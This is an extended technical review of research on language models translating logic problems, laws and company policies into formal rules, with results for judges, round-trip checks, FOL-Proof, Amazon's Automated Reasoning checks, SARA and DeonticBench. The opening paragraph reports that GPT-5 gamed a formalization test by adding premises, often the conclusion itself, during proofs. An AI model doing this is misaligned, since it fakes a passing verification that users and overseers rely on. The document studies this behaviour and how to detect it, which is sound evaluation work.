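*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on translating 303 logic problems into Lean and proving the answers. In one version of the test, the models had to fix their premises before starting the proof. GPT-5 still added premises during the proof in 107 cases, and in more than half of these it added the conclusion itself. Simple software found the additions by comparing the premises fixed at the start with those in the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it mistranslated some at the start, which the comparison could not detect. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, missed the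 error.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested three small models as judges, using correct formulas and copies with one change, such as a reversed implication or a missing "not". On the short sentences of one benchmark, the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, rejected 98% of the altered formulas. On longer sentences it rejected only half, while accepting nearly all the correct ones. A majority vote of the three judges rejected just 27%, because the other two accepted even more of the altered formulas.

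Larger judges do better. Gemma 4 31B wrongly rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas, and more than 97% of the formulas it accepted were right. That accuracy is still too low for a whole policy, because if each sentence has a 97% chance of being right, 12 sentences would all be right only 69% of the time.

Brunello and colleagues propose a more modest use of the judge, which is to choose what a person checks first. In their simulation, a reviewer who started with the formulas the judge flagged as doubtful had to inspect 20% of the FOLIO entries to make 90% of the collection correct. A reviewer working in random order had to inspect 76%. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so the real reduction in work would be smaller.

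### Translating back into English

Another check is to translate the formula back into English. A person can then compare the result with the original text, as Attempto's users could do with its paraphrases. To automate the comparison, a system can translate the new English into logic again and use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the subject. When a rule failed, a model diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong and rewrote it. After up to three rounds of repair, between 79% and 86% passed. GPT-5.2 diagnosed failures poorly, nearly always attributing them to the first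 translation, largely because its instructions told it to examine that one first. When Claude diagnosed the failures in GPT-5.2's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

The automatic version has a serious weakness because the second formula comes from the new English, not the policy. Suppose the translator writes "H >= 3" where the policy requires a delay of more than three hours. That formula becomes "at least three hours late" in English, which becomes "H >= 3" again. The solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent, and Dana, who was exactly three hours late, gets a refund she is not due. Better translators do not fix this, because they preserve the original mistake more reliably.

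In Clark and Katz's tests, the round-trip check rejected only 22% of their altered formulas on one benchmark and 16% on another.

Passing may still be a good sign, because a sentence that is hard to translate the first time is probably hard to translate the second time too. In a small blind test, a member of Amrollahi's team compared 25 formulas with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults, such as a wrong limit or a missing qualifier. A wrong limit is minor in most texts, but in Dana's case it is the fault that leads to a payment.

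Some rules kept failing despite repeated attempts to repair them, and exceptions were a recurring cause. The English version tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation then reversed its meaning.

Comparing the new English with the original sentence avoids the main weakness. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check that compares them clause by clause in both directions, to find anything the formula has lost or added. However, a language model makes the comparison, so this is another form of judging. In Clark and Katz's adaptation of the check, Qwen2.5-7B did very well on one set of short sentences and poorly on long ones.

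### Several translations of the same text

A system can also have several models translate the original sentence separately, then use a solver to find cases where their formulas give different results, such as a delay of exactly three hours. Someone at the airline then only has to decide whether a passenger in Dana's position gets a refund. The models must share a fixed list of predicates, or the solver will report differences that are only in vocabulary.

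The method depends on the translators making different mistakes. If three models each independently miss an exception 10% of the time, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But they all miss it every time if it is in a part of the policy that none of them received. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a translation is wrong, since two models may have chosen different but equally correct readings.

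### Test questions and expert review

Test questions check what the program does rather than how it looks. Someone who knows the policy writes down cases with their correct answers, and the engine runs them. Ana's case alone would miss many of the translation errors described earlier, because she gets her refund even with the wrong limit or a reversed exception. Dana's case reveals the wrong limit, and the case of Eve, who flew on time and never rebooked, reveals the reversed exception.

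A list of cases covers only what its author thought of. A random sample of real customer questions supports a broader conclusion. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 such questions right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score on 300 questions is fair evidence that the rate is below 1%. It is little evidence about rare situations, where exceptions tend to matter most.

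Only someone with authority over the policy can decide which reading was intended. If that person cannot read logic, they will need the rules in plain English.

Trained reviewers also disagree. Two people who had taken logic courses checked the formulas for Brunello and colleagues. For 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS sentences, they at first disagreed about whether the original formula was correct. Review is slow, too. The Texas rules needed nearly 200 predicates, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider checking such a translation by hand impractical at scale.

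### FOL-Proof and readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz's own system, FOL-Proof, does not ask a language model for the verdict. It works out the possible readings of a sentence from a grammar that linguists wrote by hand, then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them:

1. It checks that the formula is well formed, for example that every variable belongs to a "for every" or "there is".
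2. The English Resource Grammar, which covers a large part of English, analyses the sentence. It returns several analyses if words can attach in different ways, as in "saw a teacher with a telescope".
3. Another program lists the possible orders of "every", "a", "not" and similar words within each analysis. This step produces both readings of "Every student read a book".
4. An adapter with fixed rules converts each reading into a formula and skips any construction it has no rule for.
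5. The system matches the predicate names, allowing for differences such as "saw" and "see" but not for synonyms. The solver Z3 then looks for a situation in which the model's formula and the reading differ.

There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to at least one reading |
| Not derivable | The search was complete, and the formula differs from every reading the adapter could convert |
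| Abstain | The search was incomplete, the adapter lacked a rule, or the solver ran out of time |
| Invalid | The formula is malformed |

A certified formula comes with a record of the analysis, the reading and the adapter rules behind it, which another person can recheck.

Clark and Katz first tested the system on formulas with a single deliberate error. Two of the three tests, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, are existing collections of reasoning problems in simple, regular English. Clark and Katz built the third, LongFaithCheck, from longer sentences to make judging harder. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of altered ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

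| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 89.0% | 96.5% | 74.4% |
| Majority of three judges | 80.2% | 81.0% | 63.4% |
| Round trip with a solver | 56.2% | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| Clause-by-clause comparison by Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7% | 97.6% | 63.8% |

The perfect score on ProofWriter excludes the sentences the system cannot handle. The system certified 77.8% of the full set of reference formulas and abstained on the rest.

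The next test used real translations by Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. It covered the three benchmarks above and RuleTaker, another collection of simple rules. FOL-Proof's verdicts matched the reference answers in at least 99.7% of cases on each benchmark. The best competing method on each had a balanced accuracy between 64% and 86%.

FOL-Proof accepted 52 formulas that were wrong according to the reference answers, and all 52 matched a reading that the grammar allows. Five came from sentences like "Some girl saw every boy", where both readings are natural. The other 47 are more worrying. In 42 of them, a sentence of the form "As are not B" received a formula meaning that not all As are B, though speakers normally mean that none are. Clark and Katz point out that accuracy on these benchmarks rises to 100% if all such cases count as genuine ambiguity. For a policy, they should count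 as errors. "Rebooked passengers are not eligible" has the same form, and a formula that excludes only some rebooked passengers could receive a certificate.

### What certification does to the answers

Clark and Katz then used the certificates to decide which questions a rule engine should answer. Under the strict policy, the engine answered only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. Under a looser one, it preferred certified formulas but used uncertified ones where it had to. Without any check, it took the first formula that ran. Each cell gives the share of all questions answered correctly, followed by selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that were answered correctly:

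| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.5% / 85.2% | 85.3% / 88.4% | 51.1% / 98.6% |
| Certified where possible | 79.0% / 88.0% | 92.8% / 96.1% | 87.4% / 100% |
| Certified only | 25.5% / 100% | 70.2% / 100% | 56.7% / 100% |

The strict policy made no errors on any of the three benchmarks, but it left three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. One uncertified premise is enough to prevent an answer, so abstentions compound as errors do. If a system certifies each of 12 sentences independently with probability 0.9, it certifies all 12 only 28% of the time.

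FOL-Proof can also send a rejected formula back to the model. Clark and Katz tried this with 500 rejected translations and allowed three attempts at each. When they told the model only that its formula was wrong, 4.8% of the translations ended up certified. A short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest readings from the grammar raised it to 62.6%. In the last case, the model could copy one of the formulas it was shown. Copying guarantees a certificate, but the reading may not be the one the author meant.

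The system is far from handling a real policy. Its basic version excludes most relative clauses, pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, and words such as "may" and "must". All three sentences of the refund policy contain relative clauses, so it would probably abstain on the whole policy. Long sentences can also have thousands of analyses. Each benchmark needed its own adapter settings, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help and then tested. These settings have to be trusted, because a wrong one could lead the system to certify a wrong formula. The translation models were small, and stronger ones would probably produce more formulas that deserve a certificate.

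### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

The company uploads its policy, and the service divides the text into passages. A language model writes variables and rules for each passage, and the service merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The company can then review the result, but this is optional. Software warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and fixed templates display the rules in structured English for people who do not read logic. A solver can also generate test situations from the rules, so that an expert can judge whether the policy really allows them. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes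 a "fidelity report" that scores the translation and links each rule to the statements it came from.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. For Ana, the premises would be that she accepted a rebooking and arrived four hours late, and the conclusion that the airline owes her a refund. The service gives each translated claim a confidence score, the share of the three translations that entail it. By default all three must do so. A solver then compares the claim with the policy's rules:

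| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations do not agree enough |
| No translations | The models could not express the text in the policy's variables |
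| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents for each dollar of value, but using them cuts the discount to 25%. A 10% tax "applies to the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough in the low season. The solver found that this is wrong, because a senior who uses 15 credits pays $35.34. Two Claude models approved the chatbot's answer, which looks right because the visit costs $35.75 without credits.

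That result depends on how we read the tax rule. The total is $35.34 if the tax applies to the $32.13 the visitor spends. If it applies to the full admission price of $38.13, using credits costs more than $35.75 and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading, but only the park can say which one it meant.

### What "over 99% soundness" means

An and colleagues report soundness above 99%. Soundness here is a measured rate, 1 minus the fraction of all checked answers that were wrong but approved. In logic, the word means that a procedure derives only what follows from its premises.

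They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. They made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies. The table compares the service with language models acting as judges and with LINC, an earlier system that combines a language model with a theorem prover:

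| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% | 92.7% |
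| LINC | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

By this definition, a system that approved nothing would be 100% sound, and one that approved everything would be 67% sound. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers that a system approves. The service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as reliable when it approved an answer, and it approved almost four times as many correct ones.

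A higher share of approvals would be right if the chatbot seldom made mistakes. If it answered 10,000 questions and got 95% right, the service would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones at the measured rates. More than 99% of its approvals would then be right, but it would still leave over 8,000 correct answers for someone to revise or review. These estimates assume that the chatbot's real mistakes are as easy to catch as the altered answers in the test. An and colleagues list this as an open question.

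Requiring three translations to agree cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. It could not remove errors in the policy's own rules, because the service checks all three translations against the same rules.

### An airline's refund policy

Reviewing the rules helped in a study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After people spent several hours on the review, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Only a third of the questions were held back, so the other two thirds may have influenced the review. The sample is also small enough that a service that approved 15% of wrong answers would still reject all 18 about one time in 20.

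The review found problems much like those in Ana's policy. One passage denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model had translated both as strict rules, so the service returned "impossible" for a passenger denied boarding. Another sentence offers a possible refund if departure is at least five hours late, without saying whether passengers who took the flight qualify. No check on the translation could settle that, so the reviewers had to choose an interpretation.

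The service can also send its findings back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service approved from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged these revisions, so the increase does not show how many of the new approvals were correct.

Even a correct approval covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may find this valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

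AWS's advertising claims more than the research supports. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". In the main test, the service detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its overall accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) was 42.4%. The 99% in An and colleagues' paper is the soundness rate. The solver proves that a translated claim follows from translated rules, but the evidence that either translation is faithful comes from tests, human review and agreement between models.

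## Measured accuracy, errors and abstentions on legal and policy questions

Tax calculations are easy to mark because each has one right answer in dollars. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Télécom Paris, partly funded by CODORD, used them in three linked studies of how well language models apply written rules, with and without a rule engine. The engine sometimes improved the results a great deal and sometimes made them worse, depending largely on who wrote the rules and what kind of question the system had to answer.

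### One hundred tax cases

The first study used SARA, a test built from nine sections of the US tax code. Its developers edited the sections to be self-contained and unambiguous, and wrote 376 short cases. Of these, 276 ask yes-or-no questions and 100 ask how much tax someone owes. SARA also includes a handwritten Prolog version of every section and case, which an engine can run to get the correct answers. Because of the editing, SARA tests translation and calculation but not the choice between interpretations that a real statute often requires.

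One of the 100 calculations, reprinted in *DeonticBench*, concerns Alice, whose husband died in February 2016. In 2017 she earned $236,422, kept up the home she shares with her son, and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. To calculate the $68,844 she owes, a program has to classify her as a surviving spouse, which entitles her to the rates for married couples, and add a 6% tax on the farm wages, or $1,804.

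Jurayj and colleagues gave each model the nine sections in English, a case and the question. In the direct version, the model calculated the tax itself. In the other, it wrote the relevant rules and facts as a Prolog program, which an engine ran. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true figure to the nearest dollar. If the program failed to run, printed something unusable or took longer than ten seconds, the system abstained.

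| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | 100% | 56% |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | 66% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | 100% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Prolog | 38 | 10 | 52 | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | 100% | 48% |
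| GPT-4.1, Prolog | 39 | 31 | 30 | 70% | 56% |

Only o3 improved in every respect with Prolog, giving 19 more right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. The other three models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. For GPT-5, the engine mainly replaced answers with abstentions, resulting in 23 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong ones. Its selective accuracy rose by only four points, which could easily be chance with so few cases.

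Smaller models could hardly do the task. Two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, each produced a usable result for only three cases in 100. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 produced usable results for 44, but only one was right, so the fact that a program runs can be almost no evidence that its answer is correct.

### What a wrong answer costs

A tax error of $10 matters less than one of $10,000, but the table counts them equally. Jurayj and colleagues therefore also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost a company that took responsibility for them:

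| Result for one case | Cost |
|---|---|
| The answer is too high | The full amount of the overpayment |
| The answer is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger | 20% of the shortfall, the US penalty for a substantial understatement |
| The answer is too low by less than that | Nothing |
| The system abstains | $270, the average cost of filing a US tax return |

The average over the 100 cases is the break-even price, the lowest fee at which the company could cover these costs. It excludes the cost of running the models, which was under a dollar per question, and the labour of writing any rules by hand.

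If a program overlooks the tax on Alice's farm wages, its answer is $1,804 too low, but the error costs nothing because the penalty applies only to shortfalls of more than $6,884. If it counts that tax twice, its answer is $1,804 too high and the error costs the full $1,804.

With Prolog, o3's break-even price fell from $6,432 to $47, and GPT-5's fell from $299 to $123 even though it gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's 34 abstentions account for $92 of the $123, and its 13 wrong answers cost an average of about $240 each. Its 24 wrong direct answers cost about $1,250 each, so its mistakes with Prolog seem to have been smaller as well as fewer. But a few large errors can dominate such averages, and the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5's break-even price when answering directly is $299 plus or minus $288.

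The formula also makes some errors cheaper than abstaining. Wrong answers from o3's programs cost about $136 each on average, half as much as an abstention, so a company that followed the formula would prefer those errors. That preference may be defensible for a household's tax return, but not for a bank that would break the law by acting on a wrong answer. The formula also assumes that the tax authority doesn't treat reliance on AI as negligence, which can bring a separate penalty.

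### Accepting an answer only when two runs agree

A system can also abstain whenever two separate attempts give different answers. Jurayj and colleagues tested pairs of direct answers, pairs of Prolog programs and one of each. For GPT-5, the results were:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective accuracy | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% | $299 |
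| Two direct answers | 73 | 9 | 18 | 89% | $219 |
| One Prolog program | 53 | 13 | 34 | 80% | $123 |
| Two Prolog programs | 31 | 5 | 64 | 86% | $180 |
| One direct answer and one program | 46 | 6 | 48 | 88% | $138 |

Asking for a second direct answer removed 15 wrong answers and three right ones. This was a far better trade-off than switching to Prolog, and it needed no engine. Its break-even price was higher because the nine remaining errors were large on average, but that price is uncertain by $270 either way, which is more than the price itself. This method also gives an auditor no derivation to check, even when the two answers match.

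o3 got 65 questions right and 9 wrong with two programs, compared with 41 right and 17 wrong with two direct answers. The second program raised o3's break-even price from $47 to $78, mainly because the system abstained on ten questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, at $270 each.

### With statutes written by experts

In the second half of their paper, Jurayj and colleagues gave the engine SARA's handwritten statutes, so the model had to translate only the case. It also received five similar cases with their correct translations, which another model had selected from the remaining 99. The table gives the number of right answers out of 100:

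| Model | Direct | Model writes rules and facts | Experts' rules, model writes facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | 86 |
| o3 | 56 | 75 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | 40 |

When given correct rules and five examples, DeepSeek-V3 solved seven times as many cases as when it wrote the rules itself, and GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in translating rules, although the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the rules from that of the examples. GPT-4.1 gave 8 wrong answers and GPT-5 gave 9. Each abstained on 5 cases and had a selective accuracy of about 91%. These errors occurred despite the correct rules because of the way the models had recorded the cases.

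DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with 44 abstentions. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason at length, as DeepSeek-R1 was, favours carrying out the steps of a calculation over copying a pattern of translation. GPT-5 did well at both, so not all models that reason at length share this weakness.

GPT-5's break-even price in this setting was $16, the lowest in the study. GPT-4.1 got one more answer right, but its price was $248, probably because of one or two very large errors, since the price fell to $40 when two runs had to agree. When GPT-4.1's direct answer also had to match the engine's, the system got 47 answers right and none wrong, and abstained on the other 53. A system with a true error rate of 6% would still get all 47 answers right about one time in 20.

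Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They also gave the engine the handwritten statutes, but they included SARA's yes-or-no questions, such as whether one person counts as another's dependant:

| Model | Tax amounts, direct | Tax amounts, engine | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
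| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

The engine raised accuracy on tax amounts for all 12 models in the study and lowered it on yes-or-no questions for all 12. Nearly all of the loss came from questions that involve no arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on those questions, but only from 99% to 98% on yes-or-no questions about amounts. A plausible reason is that questions about dependants involve many small facts about age, residence and support. If the model omits one, Prolog treats it as false, while a model answering directly can still take it into account.

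SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen it in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by asking models to pick out SARA's original wording from close paraphrases. After correcting for guessing, they estimated that Gemini 3 Pro recognised at least 90% of the originals and GPT-4.1 about 31%. Recognising a text doesn't prove that a model has memorised the answer, so they also changed the numbers in the statutes and cases. On yes-or-no questions about amounts, GPT-5's accuracy without the engine then fell from 98% to 73%, but with the engine it stayed at 95%.

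That contrast probably overstates the engine's advantage. Many of the false claims in the altered test were within 5% of the correct tax, so they may have been harder to reject than the originals. On the tax amounts, the engine reduced the drop in scores more for some models than for others. GPT-5.1's score fell by 16 points when it answered directly and by 6 with the engine, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 8 directly and 7 with the engine. The correct answers also came from running the same handwritten rules that the engine used, so a mistake in those rules would not have lowered the engine's score.

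### DeonticBench

Few organisations have a Prolog version of their rules written by an expert. *DeonticBench* tests what happens without one, using 6,232 questions: SARA's 376 tax questions, 300 about airline baggage fees, 242 about immigration appeals and 5,314 about state housing law. Its main results cover only 251 hard questions. To find these, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every question, and marked a question as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. People then removed the ambiguous questions. This selection puts Prolog at a disadvantage because it excludes every question that all six programs solved, however badly the models did when answering it directly.

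Each cell gives the models' results when they answered directly, wrote a program without examples, and wrote a program after seeing worked examples, in that order. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong. The other columns show macro F1 as a percentage, on which random guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Tax amounts (35) | Baggage fees (80) | Tax, yes or no (30) | Immigration (28) | Housing (78) |
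|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 / 44 / 15 | 38 / 19 / 91 | 60 / 32 / 30 | 53 / 49 / 49 | 21 / 40 / 43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 / 44 / 33 | 28 / 40 / 52 | 54 / 20 / 29 | 72 / 66 / 61 | 18 / 41 / 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 / 28 / 17 | 30 / 3 / 78 | 26 / 16 / 24 | 58 / 52 / 38 | 17 / 33 / 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 / 22 / 22 | 6 / 6 / 86 | 70 / 44 / 29 | 7 / 63 / 63 | 32 / 45 / 43 |

The best result on tax amounts, o3's 44.4%, is far below the 99% that CODORD's solicitation considers possible with good rules. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 60%, because there are only 35 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2% by answering directly, with an interval from 26% to 57%, so the test cannot show which method is better at its best. (GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, later reached 45.8% with Prolog, which is no real improvement.)

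The baggage results are much clearer. With worked examples, o3's programs were right 91% of the time, compared with 38% for its direct answers, and GPT-5.2-Codex reached 95.5%. All the baggage questions use the same policy, so an example written for one passenger contains many of the rules needed for the next. In one case, a business-class passenger checks four bags, two of which travel free. The reference program calculates the total for every choice of the two free bags and takes the lowest. Once a model has seen that method in Prolog, it only has to fill in the new sizes and weights.

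Worked examples, however, lowered o3's score on tax amounts from 44% to 15%. *DeonticBench* does not explain the drop. Perhaps each example covered only the parts of the statutes needed for its own case, and the models copied too much from it.

Some of the yes-or-no scores are worse than guessing. The scoring counts an unusable output as the opposite of the right answer, which may explain Claude's score of 7 on immigration. On housing, all the direct scores are low, so the models must have disagreed with the answer key much more often than they agreed. Either the questions selected were ones that the models misunderstand in the same way, or some answers in the key are wrong.

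### Programs that run and are wrong

Answering the hard questions directly led to few abstentions and many errors. Using Prolog led to more abstentions, but in a large share of its failures the program still ran and printed a wrong answer.

The researchers compared the failed programs with the reference programs, but only for questions that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had failed every time. When the models wrote tax programs without examples, 52% of the failures came from misrecorded facts (such as the wrong filing status), 35% from the wrong rule and 13% from a wrong formula or threshold. On housing law, more than 90% of failures came from the wrong rule. Ordinary programming bugs were rare except on immigration appeals.

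Jurayj and colleagues found that supplying the rules removed most errors, but their models were also given correct translations of similar cases, which show how to record a filing status or a dependant. Misrecorded facts may therefore still be an important source of error when models lack such examples.

Training helped only where the task was already manageable. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, first on the reference programs and then by rewarding correct answers. Its score on baggage fees rose from 16% to 60% when it was given worked examples both before and after training. No trained version reached 10% on tax amounts.

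### Reference programs and answer keys

For most questions, o3 wrote the reference program, and the researchers kept it if it ran without warnings and its answer matched the key. Experts checked a random sample of the early programs for missing conditions and incorrect facts, and used the corrected ones as examples for generating the rest. The programs they did not check may, like the models' programs, reach the right answer with the wrong rules.

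One housing question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and the key gives "yes". The statute makes a municipal court the proper court only where the district court is not operating. The reference program omits this condition. Its rule amounts to the following:

```
first_heard_in_municipal_court
    if a statute of the state covers eviction proceedings
    and that statute mentions municipal courts as having jurisdiction
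```

The program prints "yes" and passes, but its derivation would mislead a tenant about where the case will be heard. The rule doesn't represent "first" either, so an equivalent rule for district courts would also give "yes".

An immigration example has a similar flaw. Someone posted a bond guaranteeing that a foreign national would appear. The foreign national did not appear, and the bond-holder argued that a defective notice excused the absence. The reference program rejects this excuse because the bond-holder raised it. If the bond-holder had not raised it, the program would no longer find a substantial violation. The appeal would still fail for another reason, so checking the final answer cannot reveal the mistake.

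*DeonticBench* also dropped questions for which o3 failed to produce a matching program in two attempts, so the full benchmark leaves out some of the questions that were hardest to translate. This filter may partly explain why it kept 5,314 of the 6,853 housing questions in its source.

Answer keys can also contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined the tax questions in RuleArena, the source of *DeonticBench*'s baggage questions. RuleArena's reference program let one line of the tax form fall below zero, which the form does not allow. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers, which can move a system's score by up to nine percentage points. The official scoring software also takes the first amount that a reply describes as owed or overpaid as its answer, even if the reply later reaches a different one.

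### Searching the statute without a logic program

In the third study, Dou and colleagues dropped the requirement to write Prolog. As described earlier, they put the statute in a file and let models search it and calculate in Python. The results depended on the model and on the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The table shows accuracy on the 35 hard tax calculations with a harness called Terminus-KIRA, which tries to stop models from submitting unfinished work:

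| Model | Whole statute in the prompt | Model searches the statute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% |

Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, has the best score in the table, so Dou and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that searching helps the leading commercial models and harms weaker open ones. With a plainer harness, Qwen3.5-397B scored 29%, worse than with the statute in its prompt.

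The open models also failed some attempts because they were too slow. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, and with Terminus-KIRA the open models ran out of time in 25% of attempts, compared with under 2% for the commercial models. A model that times out may still be able to apply the statute, though a time limit makes sense when a customer is waiting for an answer.

GPT-5.2's improvement from 30% to 60% calls for similar caution because Dou and colleagues set its reasoning effort to "none". *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) shows how much such settings matter. It gave six models 91 SARA calculations and allowed each to return only a number or an abstention. GPT-5.2, one of two models that answered without reasoning first, came within 1% of the right amount in 6.6% of cases. The smaller GPT-5 mini, which reasoned first, did so in 87.9%. In Kordjamshidi and colleagues'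 tests, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort got 73% exactly right. Part of the gain from searching may therefore have come from the chance to work in several steps, which a higher reasoning setting would also have provided.

Comparing scores across studies is risky even when the model and questions are the same. On the 35 hard tax calculations, GPT-5.1 scored 16% when answering directly in *DeonticBench* and 54% in Dou and colleagues' study. On baggage fees, the corresponding scores were 28% and 86%. Differences that large could hide a real advantage for Prolog or create a false one. If the 54% is right, GPT-5.1 beat the best Prolog score in *DeonticBench* without an engine.

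On baggage fees, GPT-5.2 scored 36% by searching and 78% with Prolog and worked examples. GPT-5.1 did better by searching, scoring 89% compared with 52%. Neither study tested models that could search the statute and also had to submit a Prolog program. That setup would combine better access to the text with a derivation an auditor could check.

All of these models are now at least a generation old. As of early December 2026, no scores for GPT-6 or the latest Claude models on *DeonticBench*'s hard questions seem to have been published. *Law And Order* (2026) tests GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with and without symbolic tax rules, but on 51 tax returns from a different collection, TaxCalcBench. It is therefore unclear how much an engine would still improve the strongest models' accuracy on SARA and *DeonticBench*.

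### When an engine raises or lowers accuracy

Rule engines have helped most when correct rules already existed and the answer had to be calculated. The gain was very large for GPT-4o, which could not do the arithmetic reliably, but only one point for GPT-5.1. Worked examples had a similar effect on baggage-fee questions, which are all covered by a single policy. An airline that handles thousands of similar claims under a stable policy faces much the same conditions.

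Simpson and colleagues also found an advantage for rules prepared in advance. On 949 questions from nine tasks in LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests, their company's engine was more accurate than each of three leading models. Its lead reached 41 percentage points on some tasks that require checking several conditions. But they chose the tasks themselves, and part of GPT-5.4's deficit came from the prompt's format. On 20 deliberately difficult insurance questions, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score, while three other model configurations failed the same unusual case.

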